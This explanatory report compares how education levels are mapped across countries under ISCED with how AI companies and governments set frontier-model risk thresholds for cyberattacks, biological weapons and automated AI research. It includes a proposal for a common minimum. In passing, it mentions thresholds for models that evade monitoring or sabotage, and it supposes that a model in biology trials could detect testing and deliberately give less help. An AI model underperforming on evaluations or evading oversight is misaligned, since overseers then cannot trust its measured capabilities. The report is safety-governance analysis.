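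In *Nominal comparability is not enough* (2010), Schneider used the European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries about their education, work and opinions. She compared how well detailed national qualifications and several simplified international measures predicted people's social status. Simplification always loses some information, but Schneider found that the loss varied from country to country, which can make comparisons between countries unfair.

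In a hypothetical Country A, academic and vocational upper secondary certificates lead to very different jobs, while in Country B they lead to much the same jobs. A survey that records every certificate only as "level 3" loses important information about Country A but very little about Country B. A researcher using that survey would underestimate how much education affects people's careers in Country A, and might wrongly conclude that it matters more in Country B.

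This finding is mainly an argument against using the level alone. ISCED codes have extra digits for orientation and access, which preserve some of the differences that the level omits, and the 2011 version added a full set of codes for people's qualifications. Those codes help only if a survey collects enough detail to use them and researchers do not then collapse them into "low", "medium" and "high".

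### Different skills at the same level

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests adults aged 16 to 65 in literacy and numeracy and records their highest ISCED level. The first results, published in 2013, covered 24 countries and regions. The OECD found that 25- to 34-year-olds in Japan and the Netherlands who had finished only upper secondary school easily outperformed Italian and Spanish university graduates of the same age.

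Japanese adults at level 3 score higher on average than Italian graduates, who in turn score higher than Italians who stopped after upper secondary school. The gap between Japanese and Italian adults at level 3 must therefore be larger than the gap between Italians with and without a degree. For these groups in the OECD's data, the country where someone studied predicted their score better than whether they had gone to university.

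Natascha Massing and Schneider examined the same survey more closely in *Degrees of competency* (2017), using literacy scores from 21 countries and finer education categories than most studies use. They adjusted for parents' education, language and migration background, and then for people's occupations and how much they used their skills at home, because these also affect scores. Adults in equivalent education categories still had very different literacy skills from one country to another. In some cases, people with a qualification at a lower ISCED level were at least as skilled as people with one at a higher level. Massing and Schneider concluded that ISCED levels are not a comparable proxy for literacy skills across countries.

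Even adjusted scores cannot show how good a country's schools are, because countries also differ in who goes to university. A system that admits only the strongest tenth of school-leavers will produce graduates with high average scores even if it teaches them little, and will leave many able people at level 3. Comparing young adults reduces the influence of decades of work experience but does not remove this selection effect.

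ISCED's defenders can reply that it was never presented as a measure of skill, as UNESCO has acknowledged since 1997. The OECD also treats attainment and skill separately. It repeated PIAAC in 2023, and the edition of its annual education statistics that includes *To what level have adults studied?* (2025) reports both attainment rates and the skills of adults with tertiary qualifications.

The reply is correct, and PIAAC scores do not prove that anyone has assigned the wrong code. But ISCED levels are supposed to reflect how complex a programme's content is, so very large differences in skill among young adults at the same level are at least a reason to ask whether the content is comparable. The reply also doesn't apply to Schneider's 2010 study, which tested how well education measures predicted social status, not skill. Nor would it work for a shared scale of AI capabilities, because the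 levels of that scale would exist to describe what models can do.

### Which comparisons work

ISCED is most reliable for counting people and resources at broad stages of education, such as the share of teenagers in upper secondary programmes or the number of adults who have completed at least that stage. These figures depend on where each country draws the line between stages, so small differences between countries deserve some caution. Trends within one country are usually reliable as long as the data series has no break.

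Comparisons of single levels need more care. Before concluding that one country trains far more people at level 5 than another, a researcher should check both countries' mappings to see which programmes the figures include. If the difference comes mainly from programmes like those at Austria's technical colleges, it may reflect where in their education systems the countries teach similar material more than how much education people receive.

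ISCED levels alone cannot show which country's graduates read better or which country has better universities. They also don't require an employer or university to accept a foreign qualification, which is decided separately under national rules. Researchers need a test such as PIAAC to compare skills, but they need ISCED levels too. The OECD needed both to find the difference in skills between Japanese school-leavers and Italian graduates.

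## How do AI thresholds differ between companies and jurisdictions?

AI companies and governments have no common set of levels like ISCED's nine, which statisticians share even when they disagree about where a German apprenticeship belongs. Governments hoped in 2024 to agree on shared thresholds, but several have since passed laws that use different numbers or criteria.

### The promises made in Seoul

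Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each promised to set risk thresholds, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds. Companies could define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model, so their thresholds were likely to differ from the start.

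At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU separately promised to work together on thresholds for severe risk. Their examples included models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that can evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China attended the summit where the promise was made but did not sign the ministers' statement.

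The companies did more of what they had promised than the governments did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve company policies, ten from the sixteen companies that originally signed in Seoul and the other two from Magic and NVIDIA. None is from a Chinese company, although the Chinese developer Zhipu had also signed.

The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its main declaration. Governments then legislated separately, often starting from what companies were already doing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for the Californian and New York laws. Lawmakers adopted the idea of a published safety framework but largely left companies to decide which capabilities count as dangerous.

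### What the companies' thresholds cover

The table compares three leading American developers and Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that wrote its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The wording is simplified. Google DeepMind's entries are from the September 2025 version of its framework. Anterola and colleagues compared that version's cyber threshold with those of its competitors. The other main sources are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

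| Framework | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No threshold | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. Higher: can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
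| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people | High: is worth a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research |
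| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with limited resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Speeds up AI progress substantially. A further threshold covers full automation of a research team's work |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025 | "Yellow line" as an early warning and "red line" for intolerable risk | Yellow and red lines, also for chemical weapons | Yellow and red lines for uncontrolled AI research |

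Unlike ISCED's criteria, most of these thresholds do not use a proxy. Nobody can look up whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, so the companies choose tests that they think indicate whether it can.

Companies also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. In the Shanghai framework, crossing a red line means suspending development or release. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It describes the recommendations as more ambitious and does not promise to follow them if competitors do not.

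AI thresholds change far more often than ISCED. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while UNESCO issued three versions of ISCED in about 35 years. Some of Anthropic's changes were small, but the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the April and July versions revised the one for automated research, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

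OpenAI's thresholds are due to change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company decided in August that its framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still used the framework's Critical threshold when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

### What brings a model under the law

Unlike most company thresholds, legal thresholds usually start with the amount of computing used to train a model, and some add a test of the developer's revenue.

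| Jurisdiction | Main test | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The model's provider, whatever its revenue |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with lighter duties for smaller ones |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
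| United States: federal practice | No published compute or capability line | Developers that take part in a voluntary scheme |
| China: 2023 rules on generative AI | A service offered to the public, with extra duties if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people | The service provider |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | At least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with further conditions on the technology and its possible effects | The AI business |

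The EU's legal test is based on capability, although its best-known threshold is set in compute. A model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The provider of a model above the compute threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

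Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to meet the EU's requirements. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also divide these risks into tiers based on what a model can do. Compute usually determines whether the EU's requirements cover a model, and the company's own tiers help determine how the company must handle it.

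California's SB 53 has no equivalent way to cover a small but unusually capable model. Capability matters only after a model is covered, when a large developer must assess its "catastrophic" risks, meaning risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. New York's legislature first passed a test based on training cost, but later amendments replaced it with California's revenue figure. The two states' rules on scope are therefore very similar, although New York's do not apply until 1 January 2027.

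US federal practice is harder to describe because the government has not published a threshold. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) traces it to a June 2026 executive order that called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. In August, a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Unlike with a compute threshold, a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its next model will draw this scrutiny.

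China's 2023 rules apply to services based on who can use them and how they could affect the public. The rules cover a public chatbot but can exclude a much more powerful model that a company uses only internally. Because these criteria differ in kind from the other thresholds, changing a number would not align them.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and offers it to customers in the EU, California and New York. The company has annual revenue of $2 billion and has never trained a larger model. Its computers perform 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so the training run passes the EU's threshold after about 12 days and finishes after about 58.

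The model's training compute is five times the level at which EU law presumes high-impact capabilities. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice could be due before training starts. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply unless the company persuades the Commission that the model is an exception.

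In California, the same model has used half the compute needed to count as a frontier model. The company's revenue is four times the state's threshold for a large developer, but revenue matters only for companies that have trained a frontier model or started to. SB 53 therefore doesn't require a safety framework or a transparency report from the company. New York's law will have the same result once it takes effect.

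The company then improves the model with another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. California adds later training to the original run, so the total is now 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This makes the model a frontier model in California, and the company must publish a framework and a transparency report. If the company's revenue were $200 million instead of $2 billion, it would still have to publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it would not have to publish a framework.

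| Version of the model | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| After more training, 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The thresholds applied so far don't depend on what the model can do. Suppose tests showed that the first version could help a novice make a known biological weapon. That would meet OpenAI's High threshold and probably Anthropic's lower threshold for biology, but the model would still be outside SB 53. The law would still cover the final version even if it performed poorly and had no dangerous abilities.

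The difference between the EU and American thresholds is one of the easier ones to handle. Both are measured in training operations, so anyone who knows a model's total can apply them without running a test. The main obstacle is that developers don't always publish the total.

### Different names for similar things

Some company thresholds describe nearly the same ability in different words. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's lower threshold refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees. Both thresholds are about weapons that already exist.

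OpenAI's threshold is about creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires significant help with deploying a weapon that has serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Still, the two are close enough that a shared scale could plausibly place them at the same level, with a note on the difference.

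The higher biological thresholds are less alike. To meet Anthropic's, a model would have to take the place of a world-class specialist on a team that has millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes. It would have to do so through the whole process, from designing a new agent to releasing it, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can help a single expert develop a new threat, or if it can complete the engineering or synthesis without people. A model that could fully automate the making of a *known* regulated agent would therefore meet OpenAI's definition, but not necessarily Anthropic's.

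Companies sometimes use similar names for different thresholds. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", but Anterola and colleagues find that its cyber threshold describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's "High" threshold, not OpenAI's "Critical" one. A headline about a model reaching a "critical" cyber level would therefore mean different things depending on which company made the model.

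"Catastrophic" also varies in meaning. In California it can mean 51 serious injuries in one incident. Anthropic's policy uses it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and notes that legal definitions may differ. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

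### OpenAI's informal mapping

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers compliance with both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It uses "systemic risk" to mean both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

The document combines parts of both laws. Its four risk categories match those in the EU Code. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California, as does part of its definition of loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. For cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, OpenAI sets three tiers, and these can be compared with its older thresholds:

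| OpenAI's legal tiers | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical threats | Closest Preparedness Framework level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Below High |
| Tier 2 | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Meaningful help for novices with known threats | High |
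| Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people | Helps experts develop dangerous new threats, or completes the process without people | Critical |

The last column is an inference from the wording. For cyber offence, Tier 3 has the same wording as the Critical threshold quoted in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Tier 2 resembles the High threshold but also requires the model to give substantial help to small organisations. OpenAI could therefore use much of the same evidence for its own policy, for California and for the EU.

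The document works partly like an ISCED mapping, but OpenAI mostly merges the two legal categories into one, whereas an ISCED mapping keeps the original categories and adds a common code. Readers therefore cannot always tell which law a rule comes from. The framework also refers to 50 fatalities, while SB 53 counts serious injuries too. OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm, so it may not mean to exclude injuries, but a proper correspondence table would have to show the difference.

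OpenAI's mapping shows that one developer could use a common set of tiers under both EU and California law. It does not prove that the two laws are equivalent, because a company can satisfy both by following the broader rule wherever they differ. For example, OpenAI's framework includes harmful manipulation because the EU Code requires signatories to consider it, although California's list of incident types does not include it. Other companies or a regulator would need to do a similar mapping to find out whether outsiders would place the same models in the same tiers.

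Anthropic also separates its legal duties from its voluntary policy. It describes its compliance framework for SB 53 as having capability tiers and covering cyber offence. Someone who read only its Responsible Scaling Policy would conclude that Anthropic has no cyber levels. Comparisons between companies therefore need to use the same kind of document from each.

### Different quantities

Two thresholds for the same danger may measure different things. OpenAI's cyber thresholds measure what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's measures how much additional harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

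A developer might give a model with strong hacking abilities only to 50 vetted security firms. The model can still automate an attack, so it meets OpenAI's definition. The expected harm may be low because few people can use it and most of them are trying to prevent attacks. If the developer later lets anyone download the model, its abilities stay the same but the expected harm could rise sharply. A common scale would have to record capability and access separately, or convert both into expected harm, which requires many more assumptions.

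The baseline matters too. To say that a model gives people extra help, an evaluator must decide what help they would have had without it:

- For biological threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021.
- For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- Google DeepMind's cyber comparison is with a world "without generative AI".

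A model might add almost nothing to what people could do with 2023's AI but a lot to what they could do with 2021's tools. People who agreed about the model's ability could then draw different conclusions from the same test results if they used different baselines. Fixed dates at least stop the baseline from moving each time a company releases a better model.

The thresholds for automated AI research measure both ability and speed. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five, or if the rate of AI progress doubled, meaning two years' worth of progress in one year. For example, if AI developers normally increased their effective computing power ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9).

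OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met either by a superhuman research agent or by progress at about five times the 2024 speed for several months. If AI tools tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic's speed test could be met while OpenAI's was not. Anthropic's test is not met if AI tools speed research up but other factors slow it down by the same amount, because overall progress stays constant.

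Some rules set a threshold by comparison with another model. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models "at Sol capability and above", meaning its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent extra computing power, so classifying a model at this level adds expense. OpenAI can compare its own models with Sol, but to do the same, an outsider would need to know which abilities count and how to combine them. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models has a similar difficulty.

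Companies also vary in how sure they must be that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra on 7 August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September after more tests. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it wanted. Two companies that agree on the definition and the evidence could still reach different answers if one acts on a reasonable doubt and the other waits for stronger proof.

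### Missing categories

Frameworks are hardest to reconcile when one has a threshold and another has none, and cyberattacks are the clearest example. Anthropic mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks in its 2025 policy but had not decided on a threshold or safeguards, and it dropped the category in the 2026 rewrite. It still tests for these abilities, as Anterola and colleagues note, but no result automatically triggers safeguards under the 2026 policy.

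OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has no equivalent at Anthropic or in the version of Google DeepMind's framework that Anterola and colleagues compared. This difference became important when Astra reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold would not distinguish Astra from a model that had only just reached OpenAI's High level, though its framework may still lead to stronger safeguards for Astra.

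Frameworks also differ on manipulation. The EU Code lists it as one of four main risks, and Google DeepMind and the Shanghai framework cover it too. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, preferring to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations. It later covered the risk again in its legal framework, but without tiers, because it considers its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

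Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill at deception to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. OpenAI's legal framework has overlapping loss-of-control tiers, which cover autonomy and the ability to evade monitoring, but OpenAI describes them as exploratory except for the parts about self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold also depends partly on where people use a system, which a match based only on the model's abilities would leave out.

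A company may omit a category because it thinks the risk is small, can't yet be measured, or is better handled by another policy. OpenAI gives a more unusual reason for omitting nuclear weapons, a risk it considers impossible to study fully outside a classified setting. All of these omissions could appear as the same blank cell in a comparison table. An AI table would need codes like Germany's 999 to distinguish a model below a threshold from an untested one, and from a risk for which the company has no threshold.

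## Can different AI thresholds be translated into a common one?

Comparing OpenAI's ability-based cyber thresholds with Google DeepMind's harm-based threshold requires converting one kind into the other. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues worked out a way to do this, as a basis for the common minimum they want.

For cyberattacks, this approach produced a usable test but uncertain dollar figures. It produced no number for biological weapons and a fairly simple speed limit for automated AI research.

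### From a test result to dollars

For cyberattacks, the common unit is expected harm in dollars per year. The formula for each kind of attack is:

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For each kind of attack, an analyst works out the harm first without the AI model and then with it. The difference is the extra harm from AI. The analyst adds up this extra harm across all kinds of attack, then applies a multiplier to the total to account for how the developer releases the model.

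Ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, are one example. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, causing $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in total. They then assume that a capable model leads to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60 per cent succeed. Those 3,000 extra successes add $12 billion of harm, bringing the total to $112 billion.

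The 60 per cent comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Most of the other inputs are the paper's own choices. The paper sets the figures for existing attacks so that ten kinds of attack add up to $500 billion a year, other researchers' estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime.

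Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm from a model like Mythos Preview comes to $67.9 billion a year if any customer can use it. The figure changes enormously with the type of release:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
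| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Two of the multipliers are ranges because they depend on the attacker. An amateur fraudster would rarely pass an identity check, but a foreign intelligence service could pose as a legitimate customer.

Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53, as a rough reference point for these totals. To keep damage below that figure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows (1 ÷ 67.9). The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident, while their totals are yearly and made up mostly of small crimes.

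With this method, an assessor can estimate the expected harm from a particular kind of release of a model that meets OpenAI's High threshold, then check whether that harm reaches Google DeepMind's "severe scale". The companies would still have to agree on how many dollars of harm a year count as severe. The method cannot translate OpenAI's Critical threshold, because neither of the other two companies had an equivalent.

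### How much rests on the assumptions?

Anterola and colleagues call their parameter values illustrative, and they test several of them. Their estimate for the total cost of cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the extra harm from public access would vary in proportion, from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. That whole range is far above the $1 billion reference. Using the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, a much narrower measure, would still give about $2.3 billion.

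The calculation also leaves out defence. AI can help companies filter phishing emails and fix flaws, which is most useful against the common, low-skill attacks that account for 73 per cent of the total. If defenders cancelled out half of the extra harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they cancelled out all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

Another assumption, that criminals already attacking companies gain nothing from the model, lowers the figure. If their success rate also rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the extra harm in the ransomware example would be $32 billion, not $12 billion.

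The result for vetted customers is much less certain. It stays below $1 billion across the whole range but depends on multipliers for which the authors cite no source. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as they assume, the central estimate would pass $1 billion. Settling this would require data on how often impostors pass identity checks, how often users get around a model's refusals, and how well developers protect accounts.

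The biggest weakness of the dollar figure is how little it depends on the model. These are the totals for public access when only the result of the simulated attack changes:

| Completed attacks | Model with that result | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview | $67.9 billion |

A model that never completed the attack would still come out at almost 50 times the reference, because phishing, common malware and similar crimes account for $49.65 billion, and the authors chose those figures without linking them to a test. A weaker model would presumably help phishers less, but the calculation doesn't account for that. A regulator using the dollar total as a threshold would probably capture nearly every capable public chatbot and learn little about which ones were most dangerous.

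The success rate is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimated it a second way, by multiplying the chances of completing each phase of an attack, and got 8.4 per cent instead of 60. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure in their formula would reduce the total only to about $52.4 billion, so the ability they measured again has little effect on the total.

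### A minimum without the dollars

The proposed minimum for cyberattacks would require a company to strengthen its safeguards if its model completed the whole 32-step attack at least sometimes, using up to 100 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Applying this minimum does not require the dollar calculation. Everyone would use the same software around the model and fix the number of attempts in advance.

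No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completions were a real change. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in April and introduced safeguards for it. Mythos Preview performed better than GPT-5.5 in the attack test, but it triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because that policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed common minimum would have required both companies to respond.

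The fixed token limit matters because models do better with more tokens. The institute's researchers found gains of up to 59 per cent when they raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A company that tested a model with a smaller limit could honestly report no completions, even if the model would succeed with a larger limit.

The result also depends on the number of attempts. The proposal counts the minimum as reached when the lower end of a statistical confidence interval is above zero. With the kind of interval it specifies, a single completion is always enough. A model with a 5 per cent chance of completing the attack would reach the minimum in 40 per cent of tests with ten attempts, but in 92 per cent of tests with 50. Fixing the number of attempts in advance stops companies from choosing it to suit themselves, but someone still has to decide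 what it should be.

A single test can mark only one step, so OpenAI's Astra, which reached the company's Critical threshold in September, would be on the same step as GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest higher steps, which would need their own tests, for finding unknown flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended systems. They have worked out the lowest step in much more detail than the others.

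A regulator could use the lowest step fairly soon, since an outside body can run the test. Checking a company's claim that vetting keeps a dangerous model away from criminals would require much more access.

### Why biology has no number

The formula for biological weapons is the same, with casualties in place of dollars, but its inputs are harder to estimate. Cyberattacks are so common that researchers can eventually use evidence from real attacks to correct a wrong estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot observe how many people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how much harm a successful attack would do.

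Anterola and colleagues break an attack into stages, from planning to delivery, and multiply the chances of completing each one. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing the planning and a 1 per cent chance of completing everything after it, their overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. A model that guaranteed successful planning would raise this only to 1 per cent, because almost all attackers would still fail at the practical work.

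This is reassuring only as long as the practical stages stay hard. Some can be completed in more than one way, so one failure need not end the attempt, and laboratory automation may make the work easier. Existing tests mostly measure the stages that depend on knowledge. The best models score about 52 per cent on one virology test, compared with about 22 per cent for human experts, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help an untrained person complete laboratory work.

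Anthropic's trials come closest to measuring the whole process. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. A model could also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

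Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological minimum would require instead of proposing one that companies could apply now. Experts would estimate how much a model helps attackers at each stage, and simulations would combine the estimates. A model would reach the minimum if it raised the chance of success enough (for example, if it at least doubled that chance at the 90th percentile of the simulated scenarios) and if the extra help came at the practical stages that now hold attackers back.

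OpenAI and Anthropic word their lower biological thresholds similarly, but similar wording does not by itself give them a shared way to tell whether a model meets the threshold. Anthropic wrote about Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even its lower threshold. It also acknowledged that its higher threshold, taken literally, would cover help that "many models already" provide.

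### Measuring the speed of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a speed of progress that the companies' existing thresholds already imply. They do not try to estimate harm, because nobody has experience of AI systems taking over AI research. The danger is also more general, since progress could become too fast for people to keep defences and oversight up to date.

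OpenAI's test is progress at five times the normal speed for "several months", and Anthropic's is progress at double speed for a year. If "several months" means three, both tests require 12 months' more progress than usual. Three months at five times the normal speed bring 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed brings 24 months' worth. Google DeepMind's threshold mentions progress "substantially accelerating", which is vague enough to fit either test. The proposed minimum is progress at five times the normal speed for at least three months.

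Progress is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's version of the index gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview 161 after 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4 points a year, between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and well short of the fivefold minimum. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that minimum.

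This is the easiest of their proposals for outsiders to apply, since anyone with the scores and release dates can repeat the calculation. But the baseline is a line between just two models, and a different pair could change the answer. A company could also lower its measured speed by delaying a release, because companies often keep secret when models become available internally.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are equivalent only for those exact durations. A year at triple speed would meet Anthropic's speed test but not the common minimum. This is consistent with a minimum that leaves companies free to be stricter, but the minimum is very permissive.

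The index also cannot show why progress sped up, since more computing power or more staff could have the same effect as automation. Anterola and colleagues respond that unusually fast progress may call for more caution whatever its cause. That seems right, but Anthropic's threshold requires that automation be a plausible cause.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, which helps run the international data collection behind ISCED, already has a set of AI levels. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in June 2025, are nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and handling objects. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can do everything humans can in that area.

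OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 for the other five capabilities. The leading language model in those ratings is GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. According to its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, from early that year, the indicators were still in beta and the team was still looking for evidence to update them.

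The scales have some of ISCED's strengths. The level descriptions are in plain language and refer to human abilities, which change far more slowly than AI models. The definition of level 5 therefore doesn't change when a better model comes out. The OECD also consulted widely. A core group of 30 experts built the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

Placing AI on the scales takes much more judgement than giving a school programme an ISCED code. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that many abilities, including social interaction and creativity, have no formal tests, so it relies on expert judgement instead. The rule for reaching a level is also unclear. The overview requires "most aspects" of the ability at that level, while the chapter on method refers to "all aspects". The overview puts language models at level 3 for language, although they lacked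 some features of that level, such as sound analytical reasoning. Under an "all aspects" rule, they would presumably have stayed at level 2.

The scales are also inconsistent about a weakness of language models, which sometimes make up false information. AI overcomes this at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but it can already evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3 on the critical thinking scale. The OECD says it may need to align the scales in future versions.

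A safety regulator could not use the current indicators as thresholds. They rate the best AI of any kind in each area, not individual models. Creativity is at level 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, while typical language models are at level 2. None of the nine scales covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model could become much better at either without changing level. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a later OECD work, instead compares the indicators with what occupations require, to estimate which jobs AI is closest to being able to do.

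### Breaking dangerous abilities into parts

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, proposes replacing broad thresholds with lists of smaller abilities. These "precursory capabilities" are skills that a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. For example, to break into a company network and steal data without help, a model might have to get past the network's outer defences, gain wider permissions, and move from one computer to another. Testers would check for each skill separately.

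This resembles the way ISCED levels build on one another. It would give companies earlier and more precise warnings than a single threshold such as "meaningful" help. Testers are also more likely to agree on whether a model can gain administrator rights on a test machine than on whether its help is meaningful.

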